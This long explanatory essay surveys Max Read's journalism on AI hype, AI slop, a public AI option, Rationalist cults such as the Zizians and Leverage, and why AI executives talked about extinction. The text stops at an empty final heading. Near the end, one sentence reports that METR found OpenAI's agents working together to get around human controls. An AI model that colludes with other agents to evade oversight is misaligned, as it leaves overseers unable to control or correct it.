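# Max Read on AI hype, the Rationalists and the AI industry

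## Who Max Read is and what he asks about AI

Max Read is an American journalist who writes about the technology industry and the culture around it. He used to edit Gawker, a gossip and media site, and Select All, the former technology site of *New York* magazine. He still contributes to the magazine. In 2020 he quit his job to try screenwriting in Hollywood. That went badly, and in October 2021 he started a newsletter called "Read Max". In *Welcome to Read Max*, he describes it as a "highly biased, and intermittently funny guide" to new ideas in technology, politics and culture. All subscribers get a weekly essay, and paying subscribers also get a weekly letter of book and film recommendations.

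By Read's own count, his newsletter had about 50,000 subscribers in early 2025, about 3,000 of them paying. That October, he reported in *Four years of Read Max on Substack* that he had 3,400 paying readers and that growth had slowed sharply since February. He suspected that Substack, which hosted the newsletter, had changed its algorithm for recommending newsletters, and he wondered whether the company's 10 percent cut would remain worth paying. On May 13, 2026, he announced a move to Patreon, a rival subscription service.

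Some of Read's terms need explaining. A large language model is a system trained on vast amounts of text so that it can continue or answer text; ChatGPT and Claude both run on one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly any cognitive task, though Read denies that the term has a usable definition. Existential risk, or x-risk, here means the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ends humanity's control of its future. "Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. An accelerationist wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible. A Rationalist, with a capital R, belongs to the community that grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong, which Read thinks is prone to producing cults. Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good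 with a given amount of money or effort, and it has close links to the Rationalists and to the funding of AI safety.

### Seven questions from early 2023

ChatGPT was a few months old, and Microsoft was putting $10 billion into its maker, OpenAI, when Read published *Seven questions to ask about AI*. He presented it as a research program for himself and admitted that he was not sure what people meant by "A.I." in the first place. The questions, somewhat paraphrased, were these:

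1. What is AI? Image generators, chatbots, facial recognition and imagined thinking machines all went by the same name.
2. How does it work? Read thought developers were encouraging a mood of awe, and that a plain account of the mechanism would make it harder to credit a program with mysterious motives.
3. Why is it suddenly so popular, when earlier advances caused less stir?
4. What is the culture around it like?
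5. Who is making money from it, and how?
6. Whom does it exploit, and how? Here he asked about the badly paid people who sort and label data behind systems that look automatic, about energy use, and about lost jobs.
7. Is it bullshit? It might change the world, or it might be a party trick.

He came to the list by comparing AI with web3, the plan to rebuild the internet around cryptocurrency and digital tokens, which was then collapsing. Web3's supporters shared a fairly specific vision but had nothing an ordinary person could use. With AI, anyone could try the "baubles", as he called them, and be impressed, but nobody agreed on what the technology was for or how it would develop. He added in a footnote that many AI investors did seem to share a vision of a future in which AI kills everyone.

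The comparison explains why three of the seven questions are about people. If a technology works but its purpose is undecided, much depends on who decides it. The comparison also bears on a challenge Read issued in CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the *Columbia Journalism Review*. He said he would love to see a prominent believer in AI explain why its promises should come true when crypto's had not. His 2023 essay suggests a partial answer, which is that people could use the AI products on the day they heard of them. That doesn't show whether the companies will earn back their investment, which is a separate promise.

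Later in 2023 he gathered some provisional answers. To explain how the models work, *The Read Max A.I. Reading List* recommended the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed copy that keeps the gist and loses the exact words. It also included an objection from Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that language models learn strategies that succeed on new test examples. Read did not say who was right. He was more confident about why AI had suddenly become popular. "Genuinely astonishing breakthroughs" had arrived just as low interest rates ended and venture capitalists needed something new to sell, which led to a great deal of nonsense. So his early answer to the last of his questions was that the technology was real and much of the talk about it was bullshit. His biggest fear was that the technology belonged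 to a few private companies, which were secretive about their models and run by people he did not think much of.

### Judging a technology by its scene

Read calls one of his specialties "vibes-based assessment of technological development". He wrote that he had found web3 easy to dismiss because the culture around it was so "wack". He proposed to assess AI the same way, by visiting the scene, reading the posts, perhaps even reading LessWrong, and then deciding whether the whole thing was off-putting or "actually kind of cool". He is only partly joking, and much of his later work on AI takes this approach.

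Judging a technology by the people around it is sound for web3, because a token is worth what other people will pay for it and there is little else to inspect. But unpleasant people have built many machines that worked, and a language model can be tested without considering its makers or admirers, for example by checking whether it translates a paragraph correctly.

Studying the scene can reveal the sellers' intentions, including which claims they have a motive to inflate and what sort of customer they have in mind. Both shape the product. Read's best example is from a September 2025 essay on public ownership, in which he observed that nothing about language models requires them to be "obsequious" chatbots. Executives at companies like OpenAI chose that form. Someone who had studied the companies might guess why the models flatter their users, which no one could learn from the mathematics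 alone.

Vibes are a decent guide to attention and money, but the method fails when a judgment of the scene becomes a judgment of what the technology can do or how much it will matter. Read warned himself about this in another footnote to the 2023 essay, where he explained that by "Hot Tech" he meant media attention and speculative investment. Judged by importance, he wrote, the hot technology of 2023 was the integrated circuit, as it had been for roughly sixty years.

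### Who makes slop, and who pays for it

Read's fullest reporting on the question of profit is *The Internet's AI Slop Problem Is Only Going to Get Worse* (2024), a feature for *New York* magazine. In it, he defined slop as "low-rent, scammy garbage generated by artificial intelligence". Its print title was *Drowning in Slop*, with a subtitle about a "thriving underground economy".

Read's feature opens with Neil Clarke, who founded the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* in 2006. In late 2022 Clarke began to receive dozens of versions of one story, in which the Earth's environment is collapsing and only three scientists can save it. The middle of the plot was missing, so the story skipped straight to their success. Some submissions still included the instruction to ChatGPT. By February 2023 machine-written submissions were on course to equal the genuine ones, and Clarke stopped accepting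 any until he and some volunteers had built a crude filter. The motive was presumably money. *Clarkesworld* pays 12 cents a word, according to *Editors of Sci-Fi Magazine Disgusted*, Tangermann's report on the feature, so a thousand-word story would bring in $120. Clarke blamed YouTube and TikTok videos that promise viewers an income from ChatGPT. Other people were selling barely readable books on Amazon or filling websites with generated text to attract visitors from search engines and show them advertisements. Read also found generated material in scientific journals and in the backgrounds of television shows, according to Social Warming's *Slopping over the edge*.

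On social networks, the platform itself often pays the people who make AI slop. In *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, written for the news site 404 Media, Koebler described a YouTube instructor who tells his audience that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes, then says a generated picture of a man being eaten by bugs must have earned $100 from its 700 likes. His figures are inconsistent and he is promoting the scheme, so the rate is open to some doubt, but Facebook does pay. The programmer Willison (2024) summarized Koebler's findings that the makers are mostly individuals in countries like India and the Philippines who follow get-rich-quick videos and collect money from Facebook's bonus program for creators. 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* reported that Instagram, YouTube and X also pay people whose posts go viral. In China, Jiaru Tang of the Queensland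 University of Technology interviewed small producers of AI video who worked at it for two or three hours a night after their day jobs. A few made $2,000 to $3,000 a month, according to a summary on Slashdot in August 2025.

### What one article is worth

The slop feature also raised Read's other question, about exploitation. Vox Media, which owns *New York*, had a deal to license its articles to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Read asked Vox to leave his piece out. After a call with several of its lawyers, he learned that Vox would not do so and could not tell him what OpenAI would use the work for. He signed because he needed the money, he told CJR, and the article went to OpenAI despite his objection.

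Read then tried to price it. OpenAI was reportedly offering publishers between $1 million and $5 million for an archive, and by what he called "back-of-the-envelope math" his own article came to somewhere between $5 and $50. He did not show the steps, but the range would fit $1 million spread over 200,000 articles, or $5 each, and $5 million spread over 100,000, or $50 each. The estimate is rough, and it averages a long reported feature with every short item in the archive. But his argument holds even at ten times the price. OpenAI would hardly notice the loss of one article, so a single writer has nothing to bargain with and only the owner of the archive can negotiate.

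Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, has defended such licensing deals. He argued that publishers once tailored their work to Facebook and suffered for it, whereas a license pays them for what they already produce. Read agreed that licensing was probably the smart move for management, but he objected that a deal that is good for *The Atlantic* may do nothing for its writers. He compared the licenses to the film and television rights that magazines increasingly take from freelancers. He wanted publishers to disclose the sums and the models involved. He also hoped *The New York Times* would win its copyright suit against OpenAI, because a precedent would help writers who cannot afford to sue.

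Read sees the same imbalance in how AI reaches the workplace. Facebook needed ordinary people to sign up, but he said in the interview that AI can spread because bosses and investors expect it to cut labor costs, so a small number of people will decide whether it replaces workers.

### Why people like it

Payment explains the supply of slop, but there must also be demand for it. Read discussed that demand in a November 2024 essay responding to a test by Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with Rationalists. Alexander had shown his readers human and AI-generated pictures and asked which were which. On average they identified 60.6 percent correctly, where guessing would give about 50, and the picture most often named as a favorite was an AI-generated riverside café in the impressionist style. Alexander concluded that AI seems to be good at art.

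In *People prefer A.I. art because people prefer bad art*, Read objected to the design. Alexander had left out the kinds of pictures that are easy to identify as AI or human, so his readers were comparing the most human-looking AI images with the most AI-looking human ones. They were also judging small digital files. Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer* is about 12 feet by 16 in the Louvre, and a compressed copy on a screen loses most of what a visitor would respond to.

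He accepted the result anyway. He wrote that image generators had become very good at imitation, and that of course people liked the café, because it was comforting, flattering kitsch that was easy to take in. In support, he cited a poetry experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which readers could not reliably tell AI poems from those of famous poets and on the whole preferred the AI ones. An AI imitation of Walt Whitman, full of buzzing bees and beating hearts, got the highest rating for overall quality, ahead of real poems by Shakespeare and Dickinson. When readers explained their guesses about who wrote each poem, they used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times for the human poems and 29 times for the AI ones.

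Judging by the poetry numbers, ease does seem to drive the preference, but two other steps in the essay are weaker. Read says that people prefer kitsch to art "by definition", which would mean that no experiment could contradict him. He also says that he could easily pick out the work of esteemed human artists, but admits that he had seen too much of the answer key to take the test fairly. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, the game designer Frank Lantz took Read to be saying that most people have bad taste, and connected this to his own view that context matters to every picture, from cave drawings of bison to fan art. On that view, a test without labels leaves out part of the art.

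A year later, Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year, and Read widened his definition. In *What is "slop," exactly?*, he proposed that slop is whatever its makers have "fully optimized" for easy production, sale and consumption, until it is indistinguishable from its competitors. By this definition, formulaic screenplays and crossover SUVs are slop. He argued that AI output tends toward slop too, because in one stage of training human reviewers grade a model's answers and the model shifts toward whatever they grade highly, which is usually something safe and pleasant. He concluded that slop is more a symptom of the feed and the subscription service than of any one technology, and that generative AI may itself be the product of a slop culture.

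Read himself pointed out a flaw, which is that every manufacturer makes much the same hammer, and nobody calls a hammer slop. *Clarkesworld* is harder for him to explain. It has no feed or recommendation algorithm, and it had been paying for stories long before 2022. The flood of submissions came when producing a story began to take almost no effort. Culture may explain why slop finds an audience, but AI accounts for much of the quantity. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* gives a more cheerful history, in which each new medium brings a glut of rubbish, audiences adapt, and some later art develops from it.

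### A post office for AI

Most of this work is criticism, but Read has made one constructive proposal. In September 2025, he argued in *What if the Post Office had its own A.I. model?* for a "public option" for AI, a publicly owned service that would compete with private ones as the US Postal Service competes with FedEx. He wrote it after a briefing by the Economic Security Project, a think tank. He disclosed that the think tank was paying him a stipend but had no control over what he published.

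The proposal has four layers. Public data centers would serve researchers, nonprofits and ordinary citizens. Public datasets would be free for anyone to use, within limits. Public bodies would use both to train open models toward goals that citizens had set democratically. The fourth layer would be applications designed to be useful rather than profitable. Private companies would carry on as before, so anyone who thinks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is the best person to decide what AI should be could keep using his products, and other people would have a public alternative. Read thought the moment was favorable because AI, unlike social networks, had not yet taken a fixed form.

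He gave two working examples. Empire AI, a partnership between New York State and seven universities, is building a shared computing center in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful. Switzerland has gone further with Apertus, an open model that two public universities and the national supercomputing center released that same month with federal money. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) has since cited it as a precedent in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, calling it the most powerful public model in the world. But Apertus is far too small to compete with ChatGPT, and Read conceded that this makes it "not much of an option". He also called the plan "a bit hand-wavey" about what democratic control would mean in practice, and he did not estimate what any of it would cost.

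The idea became much less eccentric in 2026. The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein proposed a government-developed model, and the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) replied that Americans rightly doubt the state's ability even to regulate AI. Read answers such objections by saying that nobody would have to use the public version, which is fair as a point about choice, but taxpayers would still have to pay for it. According to Democracy at Work's *Everyone's AI*, South Korea planned a free AI service for all 52 million residents by the end of the year, with the government supplying up to 512 advanced chips. Private companies would build it, so the service would be public more in its funding and users than in its ownership.

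American politicians have talked more about owning the existing companies. In June Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to take a 50 percent stake in AI firms, and Altman told him that he liked the principle but not the percentage, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Slashdot's *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders And Sam Altman Are All Talking*. Such a stake would give the public a share of the profits but not a different model to use. In August Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, arguing that the founders of both companies had set out to protect the public from corporate AI and had then given in to the same market incentives. Nationalization would avoid the size problem that limits Apertus, because the government would take over models that already compete at the top. It is also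 much more drastic than Read's proposal for a public model, which was meant to leave the private companies alone.

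## Why Read thinks the Rationalist movement produces cults

In 2023, Read joked that he might have to read LessWrong to judge the scene around AI. In early 2025, he spent a week on such forums for *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, an essay on a small group that the police had connected with several killings. He wanted to explain the group and why the Rationalist movement had produced several others that looked to him like cults.

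Read uses "Rationalism" as an umbrella term for many people and organizations with overlapping interests. Their main idea, as he describes it, is that people can and should train their reasoning to get better results in life, politics and business. Rationalists try mental tricks for thinking more clearly, which they call "debugging". They also work carefully through abstract philosophical arguments and then try to live by the conclusions, however ridiculous these seem to outsiders. The best-known conclusion is that a godlike machine intelligence is coming, so the best use of anyone's time is to make sure it respects human morality.

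Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Read calls the movement's godfather, more or less holds that view. He founded LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making smarter-than-human AI safe. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction that introduces many people to the movement. Prominent LessWrong members founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which mostly avoids AI and runs workshops on forming accurate beliefs and getting things done.

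### The Zizian case

Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 hoping to work on AI safety. She attended Rationalist workshops and lectures, but a senior person at CFAR told her that she was probably "net negative" for the cause, and by 2019 she had turned against the institutions. On her blog she argued that every potentially sentient creature is a person with human rights, and that eating meat is therefore a holocaust. She also believed that the two halves of the brain are separate people. According to a semi-sympathetic summary that Read quotes, she thought one person in 20 had a single good half and one in 400 had two. In November 2019 she and three associates, wearing Guy Fawkes masks, blocked the entrance to a CFAR reunion, and police arrested all four. Outsiders call her circle the Zizians, and Courthouse News reported that it had roughly ten known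 members.

The deaths began three years later. In November 2022, members of the group allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, who was trying to evict them, in Vallejo, California. Lind lost an eye and shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian, as Barmann (2026) recounts in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*. That New Year's Eve, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of LaSota's friend Michelle Zajko, in their Pennsylvania home. In January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death in Vallejo. Three days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland pulled over a car in Vermont driven by Teresa Youngblut, a young computer science student. Maland died in the shootout that followed, and another agent killed Youngblut's companion, Ophelia Bauckholt, a former quantitative trader.

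LaSota was still at large when Read published. Maryland police arrested her two or three weeks later, along with Michelle Zajko and a third associate, on trespassing and gun charges. In February 2026 seven members were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. They included Suri Dao and Somni Leatham, charged in California over the 2022 attack, and Maximilian Snyder, charged there with killing Lind. In June Pennsylvania charged Zajko with two counts of first-degree murder. *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (Keays, 2026) reported that the prosecutor said she had not acted alone but could not name anyone who had helped her. Zajko had written in a letter the year before that she did not murder her parents. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and could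 face the death penalty. At the end of September the two sides in her case were still exchanging evidence, and the judge was unhappy with the pace, according to Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026). In November *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported that LaSota had decided to represent herself in a federal gun case. The charges against her in these reports concern guns, drugs, trespassing and obstruction, not any of the killings.

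Read's essay needs some corrections. He misnames the landlord as Carl Lind, and he reports as fact that Leatham ran Lind through with a samurai sword, although a court has yet to decide whether that happened. He also links the group to "at least six murders", but the six violent deaths in his account include those of two associates of the group, Borhanian and Bauckholt, and four people from outside it.

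### Leverage Research and the circle around Vassar

One violent group of about ten people would be weak evidence about a whole movement, so Read's argument depends heavily on his other examples. The best documented is Leverage Research, a nonprofit on the edge of the Rationalist world. In 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member, described group debugging sessions there that lasted two to six hours, in which her faction tried to identify a "demon" that a rival faction had planted in their minds. She wrote that employees "genuinely thought we were going to take over the US government".

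In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk* magazine, August 2025), Ozy Brennan, a writer in the Rationalist community, explained how the research organization Leverage got to that point. Leverage started with a theory of psychology called Connection Theory. Its researchers charted how a person's goals and beliefs fit together, then tried to behave as the charts implied. When the theory proved incomplete, they experimented with bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They first used "demon" as a metaphor for such a process, but many researchers gradually came to take it literally. Eventually, even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around somebody's belief in magic.

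Read's next example is disputed. Curzi's post prompted Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, to write about her own time at MIRI and CFAR. She described psychotic breaks with similar demonic themes, people in power who "debugged" their juniors, and a growing distance from old friends and family. Scott Alexander, the blogger behind the AI art test, instead blamed a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, to which Taylor had belonged. He said that Vassar urged people to "jailbreak" themselves from a corrupt society through punishing conversations and sometimes psychedelic drugs, and that this had made some of them psychotic. Taylor disputed his version in a further post. Read admitted that he lacked the patience to work out who was right, and concluded only that it all sounded "pretty culty".

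The disagreement between Taylor and Alexander matters more to Read's argument than he allows. If Taylor is right, the movement's central institutions were harming people through their ordinary practices, which strongly supports Read's argument. In Alexander's version, the harm came from one persuasive man who had left MIRI and was turning people against it, and any community can have someone like that. It would still be fair to ask why so many Rationalists listened to him, but the case would show a weakness among the members more than a fault in the institutions.

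### The argument

Read's explanation is that "the whole Rationalist program effectively generates potential cult subjects". His reasoning comes to this:

1. The movement attracts people who doubt their own judgment and want company and self-improvement.
2. It teaches them to accept a strange conclusion whenever they cannot rebut the argument for it.
3. People protect themselves from cults partly by being able to say "that sounds nuts" and walk away without a rebuttal.
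4. So the movement gathers people whom a cult could easily recruit, and weakens their defenses.

As a way of life, Rationalism also reminds Read of California after the 1960s, though he grants that some Rationalist groups are what the name suggests, engineers promoting the scientific method. He mentions Scientology and Dianetics, the mental therapy it grew out of; est, Werner Erhard's marathon self-improvement seminars; and two violent groups, the Manson Family and the Symbionese Liberation Army. He thinks they share with Rationalism a dubious program for self-improvement, very high stakes, experiments on one's own mind, and too much openness.

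Leverage does resemble est and Dianetics, since all three put people through long guided sessions meant to clear out whatever was wrong with their minds. The likeness is weaker for the movement as a whole. Scientology has a single hierarchy, whereas the Rationalist groups were separate and sometimes hostile to one another. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running a cult and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. If the Bay Area was producing similar groups decades before LessWrong existed, the place and its habits may explain some of what Read attributes to Rationalism.

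Read claims that the movement attracts self-doubting people, and his evidence is a list on LessWrong of the sort of person the site suits. Such a person values curiosity and self-improvement, admits mistakes when the evidence is compelling, likes working things out with others, and is "not afraid to reach weird conclusions if the arguments seem valid". Read thinks each of these qualities is good on its own, but that together they describe someone "convinced of their own inadequacy". That is a big leap from the list, which would suit most graduate students in physics, and admitting a mistake can take considerable confidence. The list is also a welcome notice, so it describes the readers LessWrong hopes for, and Read has no survey of the people who actually came.

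The list does support Read's claim about strange conclusions, because it recommends the habit he is worried about. But he doesn't mention that a careful reasoner can treat an absurd conclusion as evidence that one of the premises is false. Even someone who can't find the false premise has reason to doubt a long argument. If an argument has ten steps, each independent of the others and 90 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35 percent. Brennan similarly advises Rationalists to trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it is. So the fault may lie in doing Rationalism badly, though that isn't very reassuring if many people do it badly.

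Rejecting ideas that sound nuts is a useful defense against nonsense, but it depends on the company a person keeps. Brennan observes that an easy way to make someone believe nonsense is to introduce them to four people who already believe it and keep the critics away. After a few months, the nonsense no longer sounds nuts. The defense also leads people to reject odd ideas that happen to be true. Brennan's example is that Rationalists reached correct views about COVID-19 while many others were still saying that masks did not work.

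Even if all of this is true, Read would still need to show that Rationalists form cults more often than other people do. He names five groups, including a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus and the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth, and Brennan puts the total at perhaps half a dozen. Neither says how many Rationalists there are, or how many such groups a church, a yoga scene or a political movement of the same size would produce. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that Rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, "just more interestingly dysfunctional", and reporters do write more about murders linked to a philosophy. Half a dozen groups seems like a lot for one fairly close-knit community, but we can't tell whether it is without a comparison.

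### An insider's explanation

Brennan had better access than Read and was much closer to the subject. The ten people Brennan interviewed from various groups included exes and former clients, which the article discloses. The two accounts agree on several points. Brennan says that the Sequences, the essays in which Yudkowsky set out his method, implicitly promise readers that they can become brilliant and help to shape humanity's future. People who respond to that promise often want an authority to remake them and give them a role. This supports Read's picture of the recruits better than anything in his own essay. Brennan also thinks that the beliefs did much of the damage, whereas many academics treat a cult's doctrine as an excuse for control that really works through threats, isolation and lack of sleep.

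Read and Brennan disagree about the movement as a whole, which Brennan considers "remarkably functional", and about what makes a particular group go wrong. Most members of the bad groups were in precarious positions. Some were mentally ill or unemployed, and some were transgender people whose families had cut them off. Mike Blume was also depressed, lonely and out of work when he joined an early Rationalist group house, and he believed the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed. But he learned to program, recovered, and now has an ordinary career and gives to charity.

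Brennan attributes the difference to how people spent their days. Groups with an outside goal, such as writing software or building a dome in the desert, tended to stay healthy. Those that spent ten hours at a time discussing human psychology and each other's motives did not, especially if the members also lived together and saw nobody else. Leverage is the most instructive case because it contained both kinds. The team developing a cryptocurrency was fairly normal, while the teams devoted to debugging had a reputation as cultish even among their colleagues. Both drew on the same pool of recruits, so a theory about what sort of person becomes a Rationalist cannot explain why they turned out so differently. Read may have explained why there are people to recruit, but he has not explained why most Rationalists never join a cult.

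Brennan is less convincing on the Zizians. She states as fact that they fought their landlord and the police because of an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, which told them always to escalate when threatened. In theory, nobody gains by threatening a person who will fight at any cost. But this deters only opponents who know about the policy beforehand, and a patrol agent at a traffic stop presumably does not. Read found a similar claim on a website that warns people about the group, but said he could not find the doctrine in LaSota's own writing. Brennan concedes that the Zizians have no former members to interview, which makes any account of them speculative. She cites Snyder as evidence that belief alone could lead to violence, because he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. Yet Read reports that Snyder and Youngblut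 had applied for a marriage license, so Snyder was not reading the blog in isolation. What happened in Vermont is also in dispute. In July 2026 Youngblut's lawyers questioned the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the official accounts, according to Keays's *‘Substantial concerns’* (2026).

Brennan's most useful suggestion is that Rationalists should talk more about "ethical injunctions", which are things, such as murder, that a person should not do even when there seems to be a very good argument for them. Like Read's "that sounds nuts", these injunctions let people refuse without winning the debate. They are also less restrictive, because they rule out only actions and leave people free to think about any idea.

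### Whether this bears on claims about AI

Read presents the belief in a coming superintelligence as the most famous product of the habit of mind he blames for the cults. Even if he is right about its origin, the belief could still be true. Whether an advanced AI could escape human control depends on how such systems behave, which people outside the movement can study too. Claims about AI are also at least claims about the outside world, where Brennan thinks the Rationalists have had their clearest successes, while their theories of human nature have served them badly.

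The cult argument affects how much weight to give Rationalists' agreement with one another. Taylor told Brennan that they "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". If a thousand people expect catastrophe because they trust the same three writers, their agreement adds very little to what the three writers said.

Expecting human extinction can also harm the people who expect it, even if they are right. Brennan argues that the belief can make it hard to care about much else, and that many people who hold it lack the skills to work on AI safety. Some of them attach themselves to any project that promises to help, and the unlucky ones end up in a group like Leverage.

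## Why Read thinks executives talked about extinction

The fear that AI will destroy humanity spread from Rationalist forums to the people who run AI companies, which is odd, since they were building it. Read's explanation grew out of a boardroom dispute. On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications". By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back, and only one of the six was still on the board.

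Read told the story in a newsletter, *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*. He found the affair extremely funny and not very important, but he thought it revealed how OpenAI worked. He traced the trouble to the company's structure.

### A nonprofit with an investor

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, hoping to build a safe superintelligence before a government or a corporation built a dangerous one. By 2019 the company had concluded that donations would never pay for the computers and researchers it wanted, so it created a subsidiary that could take outside investment and give employees shares, under the control of the nonprofit's board. Microsoft soon invested $1 billion and supplied the computing in return for a license to OpenAI's technology up to the point of AGI. This gave Altman a commercial interest in the term "AGI".

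Read argued that this arrangement was bound to be unstable. The biggest donors tend to set a nonprofit's direction, whatever its legal documents say. OpenAI's biggest backer was a software company that expected a return, while its board was supposed to put safety ahead of revenue. The board could legally fire Altman, but it could not make anyone stay. On Monday Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and about 90 percent of OpenAI's employees signed a letter telling the board to resign. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted to fire Altman three days earlier. Read doubted that the letter reflected loyalty to Altman, since signing it carried little risk and many of the signatories owned shares.

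Read presents Altman's firing as a conflict between safety and money, but the board never fully explained its decision. He wrote that the firing seemed to come down to a feeling that Altman was neglecting safety. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief, denied that any specific disagreement about safety was behind it. Read's guide cites a *New York Times* report that Altman had complained, weeks before the firing, about a research paper by Helen Toner, a board member, because it seemed to favor the safety practices of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers. Read looked up the paper and found it "wildly complimentary" about OpenAI. Altman presumably valued a reputation for safety if he objected even to that paper.

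On social media, people treated the firing as a battle between doomers, who wanted to slow AI down, and accelerationists. Read thought OpenAI was both, because it was trying to build AGI before anyone else while believing that AGI might well destroy the world. He quoted an article in *The Atlantic* in which employees described Sutskever leading a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at the 2022 holiday party. At a retreat for the company's leaders the following year, Sutskever set fire to a wooden effigy of an AI that did not share human goals. Read concluded that investors had tolerated wild ideas about extinction "when they weren't costing anyone money", but that these ideas now threatened their payout.

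### Four uses for a frightening idea

The next week, in Read Max (2023), Read published an essay called *The end of business-class A.I. doomerism*, in which he asks why executives had tolerated talk of extinction and even joined in. He answers that the talk was useful to them "regardless of whether or not they believe it", so he is not accusing Altman of lying. He lists four uses.

Read thinks extinction talk advertises the product. Customers who hear that a program is powerful enough to kill everyone may conclude that it can also improve their accounting software. Nearly every warning about AI's power also promotes the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urges governments to move faster because models that could hardly write a sensible line of code four years ago now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. The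 same claim could persuade a customer to buy the models.

Read thinks that talking about extinction also helps with hiring. Some AI researchers believe in existential risk and want an employer who takes it seriously. Even those who don't, he added, might prefer to work for "a cutting-edge research nonprofit dedicated to saving the world" than for a software company. Amodei has since confirmed a good part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes extinction very seriously, pointed out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name whichever practice they think the company is proud of.

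Read also argues that a vague fear can displace a specific complaint. His objection to Vox giving his article to OpenAI concerned a particular piece of work, and the company could have done something about it, but nobody knows what a company should do now about the end of the world. Executives can also use talk of the apocalypse to make their critics look silly, by treating everyone who worries about "A.I. safety" as a crank.

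Finally, extinction talk encourages regulation that protects the companies that are already dominant. If a law required outside testing before any powerful model was released, OpenAI could pay for the tests more easily than a start-up could, and legislators would probably ask OpenAI how the tests should work.

The evidence for the hiring point is good because it comes from an executive describing his own company. The point about complaints looks weaker. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own. 52 percent chose people and 33 percent chose AI agents. So several years of warnings about AI acting on its own had not made the public forget about human misuse, although they may have taken up time in Congress that other complaints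 would have received.

The record on regulation is mixed. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, which fits Read's suspicion. But he also wants evaluators inside the leading companies with roughly the access of an employee, wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and opposes any weakening of the companies' liability for harm. An executive who only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for all that. The reasons Read lists also conflict somewhat, since a fear too vague to act on would be a poor basis for detailed legislation.

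### Useful beliefs can be true

Read's four uses can explain why an executive repeats a claim, but they don't show whether the claim is true. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits when people talk about house fires, which are a real danger. The uses do give us a reason to discount the executive's testimony and look for people who don't benefit in the same way.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks on which today's models run, both warn that AI could end in catastrophe. In October 2026 Bengio urged employees who prioritize safety to leave the leading AI companies, advice that works against those companies' recruiting. A month earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Read's account allows for people like these, because he distinguishes people for whom doomerism is "a convenient cover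 story" from those for whom it is a way of life. His argument concerns the first group, so anyone who wants to use it to dismiss the risk itself also has to address the second.

Employees who stay are harder to classify. In July 2026, 1,386 people at leading AI companies, including Sutskever, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They warned that AI might develop faster than anyone could understand or control, and said that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. Many of them presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, which is some evidence that they are sincere. But asking for tools to slow research in the future costs them nothing today.

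In 2023, Read dismissed existential risk as "speculations" at most. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had worked together to get around human controls. People have therefore now observed loss of control on a small scale, though extinction remains a prediction.

### The six-week delay

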